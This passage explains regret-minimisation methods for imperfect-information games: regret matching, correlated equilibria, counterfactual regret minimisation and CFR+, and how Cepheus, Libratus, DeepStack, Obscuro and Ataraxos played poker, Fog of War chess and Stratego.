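Learning rules used in practice can cycle in much the same way. In *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret Matching Algorithms in Games*, Cai, Farina and colleagues (2023) tested regret matching⁺, a popular variant that resets negative totals to zero after every round. On a game with three actions per player and a unique equilibrium, the current strategies still had a NashConv of around 0.1 after 100,000 rounds. Having the players update in turn did not solve the problem, nor did having each assume that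 the opponent's last move would recur, but the strategies converged well when both changes were combined. Cai, Farina and colleagues also proved that regret matching⁺ converges if the game has a strict equilibrium, in which each player has only one best response, but neither rock-paper-scissors nor the bluffing game has one.

Researchers would like to use the current strategy, or "last iterate", instead of the average. Averaging takes memory for a second copy of a huge strategy, poor play from early rounds stays in the average, and there may be no sensible way to average the outputs of neural networks. Cai and colleagues proved that some modified versions of regret matching⁺ converge without averaging. If the algorithm also restarts occasionally, the distance to equilibrium eventually shrinks geometrically.

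Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?*, proved that a published variant of regret matching converges without added restarts or other changes. This variant sets its step size by the length of its vector of accumulated regrets. That length grows to a finite limit, so the step size settles, and the current strategies approach a single equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite payoff table. Li and Huang proved geometric convergence only near a unique equilibrium and only if the final step size is small enough. They could measure the limit in 184 of 216 random games, and all 184 met the step-size condition.

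A game like hold'em is far too large to write as a single payoff table. Li and Huang report that the growth of the regret list closely tracked the distance to equilibrium on Kuhn and Leduc poker, but their convergence proof doesn't extend to sequential games. For large poker games, the general guarantee still applies only to the average strategy.

### Coarse correlated equilibrium

The proof relies on the zero-sum assumption to cancel ū. In games with more than two players or partly shared interests, no-regret learners reach only a much weaker kind of equilibrium.

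A coarse correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution over all players' actions in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. The observed frequencies of each combination of actions form such an equilibrium exactly when no player has positive external regret. If every player uses a no-regret rule, these frequencies therefore approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, though they may keep moving around within it. The players' actions can be correlated even if nobody intended it, because they all react to the same history.

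In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' individual frequencies in such a distribution always form a Nash equilibrium. In other games, the set can include very bad play. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk describe a game in which two players try to coordinate on A or B, and each option also has an inferior copy that works the same way but carries a small penalty. Suppose each player gets 1 for coordinating and 0 for failing to, and the penalty is 0.1. The inferior copies are strictly dominated, meaning that another action does better whatever the other player does.

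Now suppose both players choose the inferior A in half the rounds and both choose the inferior B in the other half. Each earns 0.9 per round. A player who had always chosen the proper A would have avoided the penalty but coordinated only half the time, earning an average of 0.5. So neither player has any external regret, and the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though both players make an obvious mistake in every round.

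Regret matching would not settle on this pattern. The total regret for the inferior A falls 0.1 further below the total for the proper A each round. By the bound above, the total for the proper A is at most 2.2√T, so after 484 rounds the total for the inferior A is negative and the learner stops playing it. Gibson proves more generally that common regret-minimising rules eliminate strictly dominated strategies, as well as those that become dominated once the others are gone. A learning rule can therefore behave better than the equilibrium concept alone guarantees.

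### Swap regret and correlated equilibrium

Swap regret is a stricter standard that lets the player correct each action separately. It is how much more the player would have earned under the best rule of the form "whenever I played j, play k instead", where k can differ for each j. External regret considers only rules that replace every action with the same one, so swap regret is always at least as high. In the coordination game, replacing each inferior copy with the proper version would have earned 0.1 more per round, so the players have swap regret even though they have no external regret.

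When every player's average swap regret goes to zero, play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, which the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. Suppose a device draws a combination of actions from some distribution and privately tells each player their own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying their instruction. A traffic light is an example, because a driver who sees red expects the cross traffic to have green and so prefers to stop. The coordination pattern is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to choose the inferior A would do better with the proper A.

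Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the instructions are independent. Hart and Mas-Colell argue that simple learning rules can't be expected to reach Nash equilibria in general, partly because players who learn from a shared history won't act independently. If everyone follows their main procedure, play instead approaches the set of correlated equilibria. Under this procedure, a player usually repeats the last action, j, but may switch to another action, k, with a probability proportional to how much better k would have done in all the rounds when the player chose j. Hart and Mas-Colell originally called this procedure "regret-matching", but poker programs use the simpler rule described above.

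An adversary who knows this procedure could keep the player's regrets positive. Hart and Mas-Colell give another version that works against any opponent, but it requires solving a system of equations in every round. Foster and Vohra had shown in 1997 that players can also reach correlated equilibrium by responding to calibrated forecasts of each other's moves. None of this is necessary for two-player poker, because low external regret is enough.

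### Hindsight rationality

External and swap regret belong to a larger family of regret measures. *Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play* (Morrill, Sarfati and colleagues, 2020) defines a deviation as a rule that turns the strategy a player used into a different one. A player is hindsight rational with respect to a set of deviations if none of them would have improved the player's average result.

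They propose this as a standard for games where equilibrium strategies don't protect the player who uses them. A player can meet it alone, however irrational the others are, which makes it practical. The drawback is that whether a player counts as "rational" depends on which deviations someone chooses to include. A player who passes with one set may fail with another, as the coordination game shows.

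Measuring regret against every possible deviation takes too much computation in a game with many decisions. With n strategies there are n external deviations, but about n² deviations that replace one particular strategy with another. A player who faces ten decisions with three options each has 59,049 pure strategies, which makes about 3.5 billion such replacements.

Practical algorithms therefore use deviations that change only part of a strategy. Morrill and colleagues compare these to the ways a driver might depart from directions through a city. The driver might follow the directions to a certain neighbourhood and then ignore them, ignore them at a single intersection, or ignore them until reaching a certain neighbourhood and then follow them. The last pattern corresponds to CFR, the algorithm behind Polaris. Each type can reveal mistakes that the others miss, and no type that is feasible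 to compute covers all the others.

In a follow-up paper, *Efficient Deviation Types and Learning for Hindsight Rationality in Extensive-Form Games*, Morrill, D'Orazio and colleagues (2021) tested whether a stricter standard leads to better play. They generalised CFR to accept different sets of deviations and ran it on a collection of benchmark games. The algorithm usually earned more with stronger sets. In the games small enough to run both, it often did nearly as well with the strongest of their efficient sets as with the full set of deviations built from changes at individual decisions.

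## How was a full-size poker game solved?

Regret matching keeps a running total for every pure strategy, and poker has far too many pure strategies for that. A pure strategy fixes an action at each of a player's information sets, so adding an information set with two actions doubles the number of pure strategies. In Kuhn's three-card game, each player has six information sets and so 2⁶ = 64 pure strategies. *Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved*, by Bowling, Burch and colleagues, reports that Leduc hold'em has 288 information sets and more than 10⁸⁶ pure strategies. Heads-up limit hold'em has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets.

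A more compact form of linear programming avoids this explosion, but its memory use still grows with the square of the number of information sets. In 1997, the computer scientists Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer wrote that "it is unlikely that we will ever be able to" solve full-scale poker.

Ten years later, *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, by Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). CFR runs regret matching separately at each information set, so it stores a few numbers per information set instead of one per strategy.

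### Regret at a single decision

Two copies of the algorithm play each other for many rounds. In each round, CFR does the following at every information set I:

1. It works out how likely the players are to reach each position in I. This reach probability is the product of the probabilities of all the moves leading there, including the deal. CFR leaves out the player's own moves and keeps only those of chance and the opponent. Call the result q(h) for a position h.
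2. It calculates the counterfactual value of each action a, which is v(I, a) = Σ q(h) × u(h, a). The sum runs over the positions in I, and u(h, a) is the player's expected payoff from taking a at h if both players then follow their current strategies.
3. It subtracts the average value of the player's current strategy at I from v(I, a). The difference is the regret for a, which CFR adds to that action's running total.
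4. It uses regret matching on these totals to choose the strategy at I for the next round.

The values are called "counterfactual" because they assume that the player did everything possible to reach the information set I. If CFR weighted the values by the probability of the player's own moves, a player who stopped making the moves that lead to an information set would also stop learning there, and might never find out that better play would make it worth reaching.

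### One update in Kuhn poker

*An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) teaches the algorithm with Kuhn poker, which is small enough to follow by hand. Suppose the first player holds the 2 and passes, and the second player bets. The first player must either fold and lose the 1 unit they have already put in the pot, or call and win or lose 2. The algorithm starts with both players choosing every action with probability 1/2.

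| Second player's card | Chance of this deal | Chance of the bet | Reach, q(h) | Payoff for folding | Payoff for calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/12 | −1 | +2 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/12 | −1 | −2 |

The reach column leaves out the first player's own probability of passing to get here, which is 1/2. The counterfactual value of folding is −1/12 − 1/12 = −1/6, and that of calling is 2/12 − 2/12 = 0. A player who mixes them equally gets −1/12. The regrets are therefore −1/12 for folding and +1/12 for calling, so the player will always call here in the second round.

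The same calculation at the other information sets makes the first player open with a bet on every card and the second player bet with the 1 and the 3 after a pass. So in the second round the first player never passes and never reaches this decision, but CFR still updates it. The second player now always bets with the 1 or the 3, so each reach probability is 1/6. Folding is worth −1/3 and calling is still worth 0. The running totals become −5/12 for folding and +1/12 for calling.

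To compute the average strategy, CFR weights each round's strategy at I by the probability that the player's own moves led there. That weight was 1/2 in the first round and zero in the second, so the average strategy still calls half the time. In Kuhn's solution, the first player should call here between a third and two-thirds of the time. Neller and Lanctot say the most common misunderstanding of CFR is expecting the final strategy to converge, rather than the average.

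### Why local regrets are enough

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's total regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at that player's information sets:

R_T ≤ Σ R_T⁺(I)

Here R_T⁺(I) is the largest running total at I, or zero if none is positive. One way to see why is to change the player's strategy into the best fixed strategy one decision at a time, from the start of the game to the end. Each change gains exactly the regret for the new action at that information set if the new strategy's earlier actions lead towards that set, and nothing otherwise. The total gain therefore can't exceed the sum of all the positive regrets.

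Regret matching keeps each term small, which gives a bound on the average regret:

R_T/T ≤ ΔN√A / √T

N is the number of information sets the player has, A is the largest number of actions at any of them, and Δ is again the difference between the largest and smallest payoffs. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average strategies therefore approach equilibrium.

For Kuhn poker, the bound is 4 × 6 × √2 / √T, or about 34/√T, so guaranteeing an average regret of 0.01 would take 11.5 million rounds. The bound also implies that doubling the number of information sets could quadruple the number of rounds needed. In experiments with simplified hold'em, Zinkevich and colleagues found that the number only doubled.

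Their largest simplified game had 57 million information sets. After two billion rounds, which took less than two weeks on four processors, the strategy's exploitability within that game was 2.2 mbb/g.

### Sampling part of the game

The program could run those two billion rounds because each one covered only a tiny part of the game. In each round, it drew one sequence of simplified cards for the two players and updated only the information sets that could occur with those cards.

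*Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games* (Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues) generalised this into a family of methods called Monte Carlo CFR. The program samples some of the ways the game could go and divides each result by the probability of sampling it, which makes the regrets noisy but correct on average. In the first round of the Kuhn example, if the program samples one deal, the regret for calling is +3/4 when the opponent has the 1 and −1/4 when the opponent has the 3. Each of these deals comes up one time in six, and the other four don't involve this decision, so the average is (3/4 − 1/4)/6 = 1/12, the same as before.

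"External sampling" draws the cards and the opponent's actions at random but tries all of the player's own actions. Lanctot and colleagues proved that, for a chosen level of confidence, it needs only a constant factor more rounds than full CFR. In games where the players make about equally many decisions, each round covers roughly the square root of the number of positions. "Outcome sampling" follows a single play of the game each round. It requires only the opponent's actions, not their strategy, so a program could use it to learn during a match.

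On a seven-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, one round of full CFR took 110 seconds, compared with 150 milliseconds for external sampling and 150 microseconds for outcome sampling. Both sampling methods reached a NashConv below 0.5 after visiting a few million positions, while full CFR needed 2.5 billion. But on a version of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves, outcome sampling did worse than full CFR.

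*Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* notes that variations of Monte Carlo CFR produced the initial strategies of Libratus and of Pluribus, a later program for six-player poker.

Sampling saves time, but the program still needs a table with an entry for every information set. In *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Brown, Lerer and colleagues later replaced the table with neural networks, which need less expert knowledge of the game. Learned approximations also have drawbacks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) compared reinforcement learning from samples with exact dynamic programming, which goes through every state of a known problem. The exact method generally matched or beat the sampled one where it was feasible. The simulations covered problems such as pricing and inventory control, so they are only loose evidence about poker.

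### CFR+

The program that solved limit hold'em also used full sweeps. Its algorithm, CFR+, came from Oskari Tammelin, a programmer with no university affiliation who joined three of the Alberta researchers. Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold’em*, list four differences from ordinary CFR:

- CFR+ updates the whole game in every round, without sampling.
- The players update in turn instead of simultaneously.
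- Later rounds count for more in the average strategy, with round t getting a weight proportional to t.
- Regret matching⁺ replaces regret matching, so negative totals go back to zero after every round.

Tammelin and colleagues consider the last change the most important. In the Kuhn example, folding had a total of −5/12 after two rounds. Suppose the second player stops bluffing and bets only with the 3. Calling then loses 2, while folding loses 1, and each round adds 1/6 to the total for folding. Ordinary regret matching needs three such rounds before the total is positive and the player starts to fold. With regret matching⁺, the total starts from zero, and after one round the player folds two-thirds of the time.

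Tammelin and colleagues proved that regret matching⁺ has low regret even compared with a strategy that changes its action a few times. Ordinary regret matching can have high regret even when that strategy changes its action only once.

The worst-case bound for CFR+ shrinks no faster than the one for CFR, but CFR+ was much faster in tests. On random games with 1,000 strategies per player, CFR took 510 rounds to reach an exploitability of 0.001, and CFR+ took 83. To reach 0.0001, CFR+ needed 331 rounds, while CFR still hadn't reached it after 10,000.

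### Limit hold'em

Many of hold'em's information sets are equivalent, because swapping hearts and spades throughout a hand makes no difference. Removing these duplicates left 1.38 × 10¹³ information sets, still hundreds of times more than in any game researchers had solved before.

Storing the regrets and strategy in the ordinary way would have taken 262 terabytes. Bowling and colleagues rounded the numbers to integers and arranged similar hands next to each other, so that each value helped predict the next and the data compressed well. This cut the storage to 10.9 terabytes, spread over the disks of 200 computers with 24 processor cores each. The team split the game after the second betting round into 110,565 parts, which the computers could update in parallel. One round of CFR+ took about an hour. The whole computation took 1,579 rounds and 68.5 days, or 900 years of work for a single core.

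The resulting program, Cepheus, has a directly measured exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g. After so few rounds in such a large game, the general bound for CFR+ is still far higher than anyone could lose in a hand. That bound also covers the average strategy, which Cepheus doesn't use. Its designers measured both the average and the current strategy, and chose the current one because it was less exploitable. They had no proof that the current strategy would converge, and the small games that Cai and colleagues tested show that it sometimes doesn't. But they didn't need one, because a best-response calculation over the full game measures a strategy's exploitability regardless of how the program found it.

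The calculation also puts the value of the game, meaning the dealer's average winnings under perfect play, between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/g. On average, Cepheus wins at least the lower amount as the dealer and loses at most the upper amount in the other seat.

Some of Cepheus's play supports conventional wisdom, such as the view that the dealer should rarely just call as a first action. Cepheus does so 0.06% of the time. Other choices are more surprising. Many strong players make the last allowed raise before the flop with a wide range of hands, but as the dealer Cepheus does this less than 0.01% of the time, even with a pair of aces. When it isn't the dealer and the dealer raises first, it folds less often than most people do. Other equilibrium strategies may differ, so these habits aren't necessarily the only correct ones.

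### "Essentially solved"

A game is "weakly solved" when someone has found a strategy that guarantees the game's value from the starting position. Cepheus falls slightly short of that, so Bowling and colleagues call limit hold'em "essentially weakly solved", meaning that a person couldn't show with 95% confidence that the strategy is imperfect, even after a lifetime of play.

They imagine someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, and always makes the best response to Cepheus. That is about 61 million hands. One hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, and a result must be 1.64 standard errors above zero to count as significant. The threshold is therefore

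1.64 × 5 / √(200 × 12 × 365 × 70) ≈ 0.00105 big blinds per hand

or just over 1 mbb/g. Cepheus is below it, but not by much. Its perfect opponent would expect to finish about 60,000 big blinds ahead, with a standard deviation of 39,000, and would have roughly a 6% chance of finishing behind.

So the definition concerns what a player could notice, even though 60,000 big blinds is a lot of money. The threshold also depends on how noisy the match is. The duplicate format used for Polaris cut the standard deviation to about 1.8 big blinds. Over the same number of hands, that format would lower the threshold to roughly 0.4 mbb/g, which Cepheus would not meet.

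### How much does Cepheus win?

In an extended version of *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) measured how much Cepheus won against older programs from Alberta, over two million hands each in duplicate format. The table compares these winnings with what a best response would have won, in thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/g).

| Program | Best response wins | Cepheus wins |
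|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 23 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR (2012) | 37 | 9 |

Cepheus won only 4% of the most it could have won from Hyperborean 2009, and 9% from Polaris 2008, the program that had beaten a team of professionals. Hyperborean 2009's designers solved the game in separate pieces so that the program could distinguish more hands. It did better against Cepheus than its predecessor did but was much more exploitable, so match results alone would have made it look like a clear improvement.

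The differences are also hard to detect in ordinary matches. Over 100,000 hands without the duplicate format, the margin of error would be 31 mbb/g, more than Cepheus's edge over any program in the table.

Visitors to a public website lost much more, an average of 170 mbb/g over the 3.56 million hands they played against Cepheus in two years. Most of them gave up before finishing a single 100-hand match, so Bowling and colleagues looked separately at the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands. To avoid mistaking luck for skill, they used half of each player's hands to sort the players into five equal groups and the other half to measure how each group did.

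The weakest group lost 225 mbb/g to Cepheus and the strongest lost 87. Professionals commonly aim to win 50 mbb/g from a weaker opponent, and Cepheus won more than that from every group without adapting to anyone. The strongest group was the best fifth of a website's regular visitors, who may still be well below professional standard. They lost more to Cepheus than any of the older programs did, including programs that a best response could beat for hundreds of mbb/g. The people presumably made more of the mistakes that lose money against an equilibrium strategy, such as calling with hopeless hands.

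## How did Libratus and DeepStack defend a game too large to solve?

In an hour, 200 computers could go through every decision point in limit hold'em. No computer could do that even once for heads-up no-limit hold'em, which has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, mostly because players can bet any whole number of dollars up to the $20,000 in front of them. Two programs still beat professionals at it, DeepStack in late 2016 and Libratus in January 2017. Both worked out much of their strategy during the hand, for the part of the game they had reached. It was hard to do this without creating a weakness elsewhere.

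### A smaller game

In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm describe how they built Libratus at Carnegie Mellon University. They began with an abstraction, a smaller version of the game that treats similar situations as the same.

Bet abstraction keeps only some of the possible bets. A bet of $101 hardly differs from one of $100, so the smaller game can leave it out. Most of Libratus's bet sizes were simple fractions or multiples of the pot. Card abstraction groups similar hands, as PsOpti's buckets did. Libratus distinguished every hand in the first two betting rounds. For the third round, an algorithm sorted 55 million possible hands into 2.5 million groups, and for the fourth it sorted 2.4 billion into 1.25 million, or nearly 2,000 hands per group.

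Brown and Sandholm solved the smaller game with a sampling version of CFR that ran about three times faster because it usually skipped actions with very negative regret. They call the resulting strategy the blueprint. It approximates an equilibrium of the smaller game, but opponents play the full game, where they can tell apart hands that the blueprint treats as identical and make bets that it doesn't include. The usual remedy for a missing bet was to round it to a nearby size. If the blueprint includes bets of $100 and $200, rounding works for a bet of $101, but the best response to $150 may differ a lot from the best response to either.

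Libratus therefore followed the blueprint only early in a hand. No later than the third betting round, it began solving the rest of the hand again in more detail, without grouping any cards.

### Why the rest of a hand can't be solved alone

A chess program can analyse a position without considering how it arose, but in poker the best strategy for one part of the game can depend on parts the players never reached. Brown and Sandholm (2017) show this with a coin game in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*.

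A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only its owner sees the result. The owner can sell the coin, which earns $0.50 on average if it is heads and loses $0.50 if it is tails. If the owner doesn't sell, a second player guesses which side came up. The owner loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong.

If the guesser picks heads with probability h, an owner who doesn't sell earns an average of 1 − 2h dollars with heads and 2h − 1 dollars with tails. At h = 1/4, these are $0.50 and −$0.50, the same as selling, so the owner averages zero whatever they do. At any other h, the owner can average more than zero. If tails were the side that sold for a profit, the best h would be 3/4, even though the rules for guessing would be the same. Someone who looked only at the guessing part of the game would probably choose 1/2, which is wrong in both cases.

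Earlier programs got around this by assuming that the opponent had followed the blueprint up to that point. In Brown and Sandholm's example, the blueprint has the owner keep three-quarters of the heads and half of the tails, so 60% of the coins that reach the guesser are heads. The guesser's best response is to always guess heads. But an owner who notices this can sell every heads and keep every tails, for an average of $0.75.

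The guesser's blueprint was to pick heads half the time, pick tails a quarter of the time and forfeit the rest of the time. Forfeiting loses as much as a wrong guess. An owner could win at most $0.50 on average against this blueprint, so the new calculation made a poor strategy worse. Brown and Sandholm call this kind of recalculation unsafe subgame solving. It amounts to opponent modelling with a single hypothesis, and the program has no protection if that hypothesis is wrong.

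### The alternative payoff

Safe subgame solving drops the assumption. The program adds an imaginary choice at the start of the subgame, where the opponent can either play on or stop and take a payoff fixed for each hand they might hold. In the original method, this payoff is the most the opponent could earn with that hand if the program kept its old strategy.

The program then solves this enlarged subgame. The program could always hold the opponent to the alternative payoffs by keeping its old strategy, so the solution must do at least as well against every hand. The opponent can't gain from the change, however they played earlier.

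In the coin game, the most the owner can earn by keeping the coin against the old strategy is $0 with heads and $0.50 with tails. If the guesser stops forfeiting and guesses heads with probability h, the new strategy must satisfy 1 − 2h ≤ 0 and 2h − 1 ≤ 0.5. So h must be between 1/2 and 3/4, which rules out always guessing heads. A version called Maxmargin maximizes the smallest improvement across the opponent's hands. It chooses h = 5/8, which cuts the owner's best average from $0.50 to $0.375.

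But the condition also rules out the best strategy, h = 1/4, because that strategy would let the owner earn $0.50 instead of $0 by keeping heads. This increase would be harmless, since the owner can already get $0.50 by selling. Libratus makes two changes to avoid being this cautious.

A sensible opponent would fold some hands before reaching a later subgame. One is a two and a seven of different suits, the worst starting hand in heads-up hold'em. If a new strategy gives that hand slightly more in the subgame, nobody can profit from it, because a player would lose more by getting there with the hand than they would gain. Libratus therefore raises the alternative payoff for such a hand by the size of the mistake needed to arrive with it, and can concentrate on hands the opponent might really have.

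Libratus also bases the payoffs on estimates of what each hand would earn against the best strategy available in the subgame, instead of on its old strategy. In the coin game, the correct values are $0.50 for heads and −$0.50 for tails, which make h = 1/4 the only solution.

### The 2Δ bound

The estimates may be wrong, so Brown and Sandholm proved a limit on the damage. Let σ* be the least exploitable strategy the program could reach by changing its play only inside the subgames. Suppose every estimate is within Δ of what the opponent could really earn with that hand against σ*. Then the new strategy σ satisfies

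exploitability(σ) ≤ exploitability(σ*) + 2Δ

Each Δ comes from a separate step. Against σ*, no hand earns more than its estimate plus Δ. The program chooses the strategy that minimizes the largest excess over the estimates, so no hand can exceed its estimate by more than Δ against that strategy either. The estimates may also be too high by up to Δ, for a total of 2Δ.

If the estimates in the coin game were $0.30 and −$0.30, Δ would be 0.2. The method would then set h to 0.35, and the owner could average at most $0.10, below the bound of $0.40.

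The bound is relative to σ*, which keeps any mistakes the blueprint makes before the subgame. No one knows Δ for full no-limit hold'em, but Brown and Sandholm have evidence that a poor strategy can still produce good estimates. In one smaller hold'em game, they solved an abstraction 0.02% the size of the original. A worst-case opponent could beat the resulting strategies by 112 mbb/g in one seat and 21 in the other, yet the abstraction gave a value of 35 mbb/g for the game, close to the true value of 37.

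### Tests on small games

Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability directly in three reduced versions of hold'em with two or three betting rounds. These are the results in mbb/g:

| | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subgame solving | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Unsafe | 5.51 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Safe | 22.6 | 9.84 | 72.6 |

Their conference paper gives figures a tenth as large for all three methods in the small game. The smaller figures are probably right, because the paper also reports exploitabilities of 88.7 and 37.4 for two coarser abstractions of the same game, and a finer abstraction should be less exploitable. The comparison between methods is the same either way.

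Safe solving cut exploitability by at least a factor of four in every game. Unsafe solving did best in the small game. In the large two-round game, it cut exploitability from 284 to 66 and from 165 to 38 with two coarser blueprints, but made the strategy almost ten times more exploitable with the most detailed one, so success in one test did not reliably predict success in the next.

The "safe" row uses estimated payoffs, which could in theory leave a strategy more exploitable than the blueprint. The original version rules this out, but it produced more exploitable strategies than the version with estimates, with exploitability of 23.1 in the large two-round game and 252 in the three-round game.

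Another experiment dealt with bets missing from the abstraction. When an opponent makes such a bet, Libratus builds and solves a new subgame that includes it. The alternative payoff for each hand is the best result the opponent could have had by choosing an action already in the abstraction, so an unusual bet shouldn't gain them anything. Libratus repeats this each time the opponent makes another such bet in the hand, which is why Brown and Sandholm call it nested subgame solving.

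They tested it on a small game with three bet sizes, one of which the abstraction left out. Rounding the missing bet to one of the others left the strategy exploitable for 1,465 mbb/g, about twice what a player loses by folding every hand of ordinary hold'em. Nested safe solving reduced this to 119 mbb/g, and the unsafe version reduced it to 148.

Brown and Sandholm computed exploitability only for these small games. Nobody has an exact figure for Libratus's exploitability in full no-limit hold'em, where the evidence comes from matches. Against Baby Tartanian8, their earlier program and the leading one at the time, Libratus's blueprint alone lost by 8 mbb/g, with a margin of error of 15. With nested subgame solving, Libratus won by 63 mbb/g, with a margin of error of 28.

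### Repairs overnight

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou, all specialists in heads-up no-limit. The four players split a $200,000 prize pool, mostly according to how well each did compared with the others.

Libratus still rounded unfamiliar bets in the early rounds, where it usually followed the blueprint, so its four opponents could look for bet sizes that it rounded badly. Each night, the program picked sizes that they had used often in the first betting round and that were far from any in the blueprint. It computed strategies for responding to these sizes and added those that were ready by morning to the blueprint.

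This process used the opponents' bets to find where Libratus's own strategy needed more detail, not to predict how they would play. Libratus filled those gaps with the same equilibrium methods as before, so a repair prompted by one player's bets worked against every player.

Brown and Sandholm largely avoided exploiting the opponents' mistakes because trying to do so "opens up oneself to being exploited", though they note that a family of more conservative techniques is an exception. Libratus won by 147 mbb/g and finished ahead of each of its four opponents. The chance of a margin that large between equal players is about 0.0002, if the hands are treated as independent.

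### DeepStack

*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) took the same idea further. DeepStack has no blueprint for the whole game. Each time it has to act, it solves the current situation, uses the resulting strategy for one action and then throws it away.

Between decisions, DeepStack stores only two lists. One is its own range, the probability that it would hold each possible hand given how it has played. The other gives a value for each hand the opponent might hold. Like the alternative payoff, this value limits what the opponent can earn with that hand. When DeepStack acts, it updates its range by Bayes' rule and takes new opponent values from the solution it has just computed. When a shared card appears, it removes impossible hands from its range and updates the opponent values again. Neither list changes when the opponent acts. Unlike Loki, which revised its estimate of an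 opponent's cards after every bet, DeepStack never estimates which cards its opponent has.

Solving to the end of each hand would take too long, so DeepStack looks only a few actions ahead and uses neural networks to estimate the rest. A chess program can estimate the value of a position with a single number, but the value of a poker hand depends on which other hands both players could have. DeepStack's networks therefore take the pot size, the shared cards and both players' ranges, and return a value for every hand each player might hold. Moravčík and colleagues solved 10 million random situations with four shared cards and trained one network on the results. They used that network to help solve a million situations with three shared cards, then trained a second network on those.

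They proved that if the networks' errors are below ε and each solution uses T rounds of CFR, then

exploitability < k₁ε + k₂/√T

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. But this assumes that DeepStack considers every legal bet. In play it considered only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and going all-in, which cut the calculation from as many as 10¹⁷ decision points to about 10⁷. A single graphics card could solve that in under five seconds. Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that this shortcut "voids" the guarantee. Exact exploitability is out of reach for DeepStack too, though a partial search found no way to beat it.

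DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals from 17 countries and won by 492 mbb/g. Only 11 finished the 3,000 hands they were asked to play. Moravčík and colleagues used a method that removes most of the luck from the results, and found that DeepStack had a statistically significant lead over ten of the 11. It led the eleventh by an estimated 70 mbb/g, but that could have been chance.

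DeepStack's winning margin was more than three times Libratus's, but this doesn't make it the better program. Brown and Sandholm point out that DeepStack's opponents weren't heads-up specialists, and that nobody had shown it could beat the best earlier programs. Its opponents also had less at stake, with prizes of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars for the top three.

### Fog of War chess and Stratego

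Both programs rely on the fact that a hold'em player can have only 1,326 different hands, few enough for a program to store a value for each. Other games have far too much hidden information for that.

In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their own pieces could move to, and they win by capturing the king. A player often can't tell which of a million positions is the real one. Poker-style subgame solving also has to include positions that the player has ruled out but the opponent might still consider possible, then those the opponent might think the player considers possible, and so on. The full set contains at most 1.6 million combinations of cards in heads-up hold'em, but Zhang and Sandholm (2025) calculate in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* that it can reach 10¹⁸ positions in Fog of War chess.

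Their program, Obscuro, cuts this chain short by dropping a position once it can infer that the opponent knows it has ruled that position out. Zhang and Sandholm accept that this is "not always game-theoretically sound", because a dropped position could still affect the best move. Obscuro also randomises among at most three moves, and often doesn't randomise at all. This should make it more predictable, but it scored 70% over 1,000 games against a version without these limits. That result doesn't show whether Obscuro became easier to exploit.

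Obscuro beat the top-ranked human player 16–4. They played ten games a day for two days, so the human had a night to study the first ten.

Newer programs have done without poker-style subgame solving. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network for a real-time strategy game by having it play itself and reinforcing what led to wins. After a week of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. Simple self-play has no general guarantee of approaching equilibrium, and can cycle through the same strategies, like the players in the bluffing game.

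In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, which can be done in more than 10³³ ways. DeepNash, a program from DeepMind, won 19 games and lost 9 at the 2023 world championship, but lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) then built Ataraxos, described in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, for less than $8,000 in computing costs. They estimated that the computing for DeepNash cost at least $3 million. To prevent cycling, they penalised Ataraxos for straying too far from random play and for changing too much at once. As training went on, they weakened the first penalty and made each change smaller.

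Before each move, Ataraxos guesses the opponent's hidden pieces and plays out possible continuations. The network that makes these guesses learned from games Ataraxos played against itself, so it assumes the opponent arranges and moves pieces as Ataraxos would. Unsafe subgame solving makes much the same assumption. Ataraxos limits the risk by letting the search change its trained strategy only slightly. When Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty that keeps the search close to that strategy, Ataraxos's Elo rating fell from 2218 to 1733, below the 2095 it achieved without search. They concluded that the unrestricted search was relying on quirks of Ataraxos's own network that other opponents didn't share.

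The evidence for Ataraxos comes from match results, not a bound on exploitability. Sokota and colleagues designed the main match to give a human a good chance of finding a weakness. Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, played 20 games over three weeks, knowing that the program would not adapt to him. He won one, drew four and lost 15. In Barrage, a version with eight pieces each, he lost to Ataraxos without search 26–21, with three draws. He then played another 50 games against the full program, which arranged its pieces the same way, and lost 31–14, with five draws.

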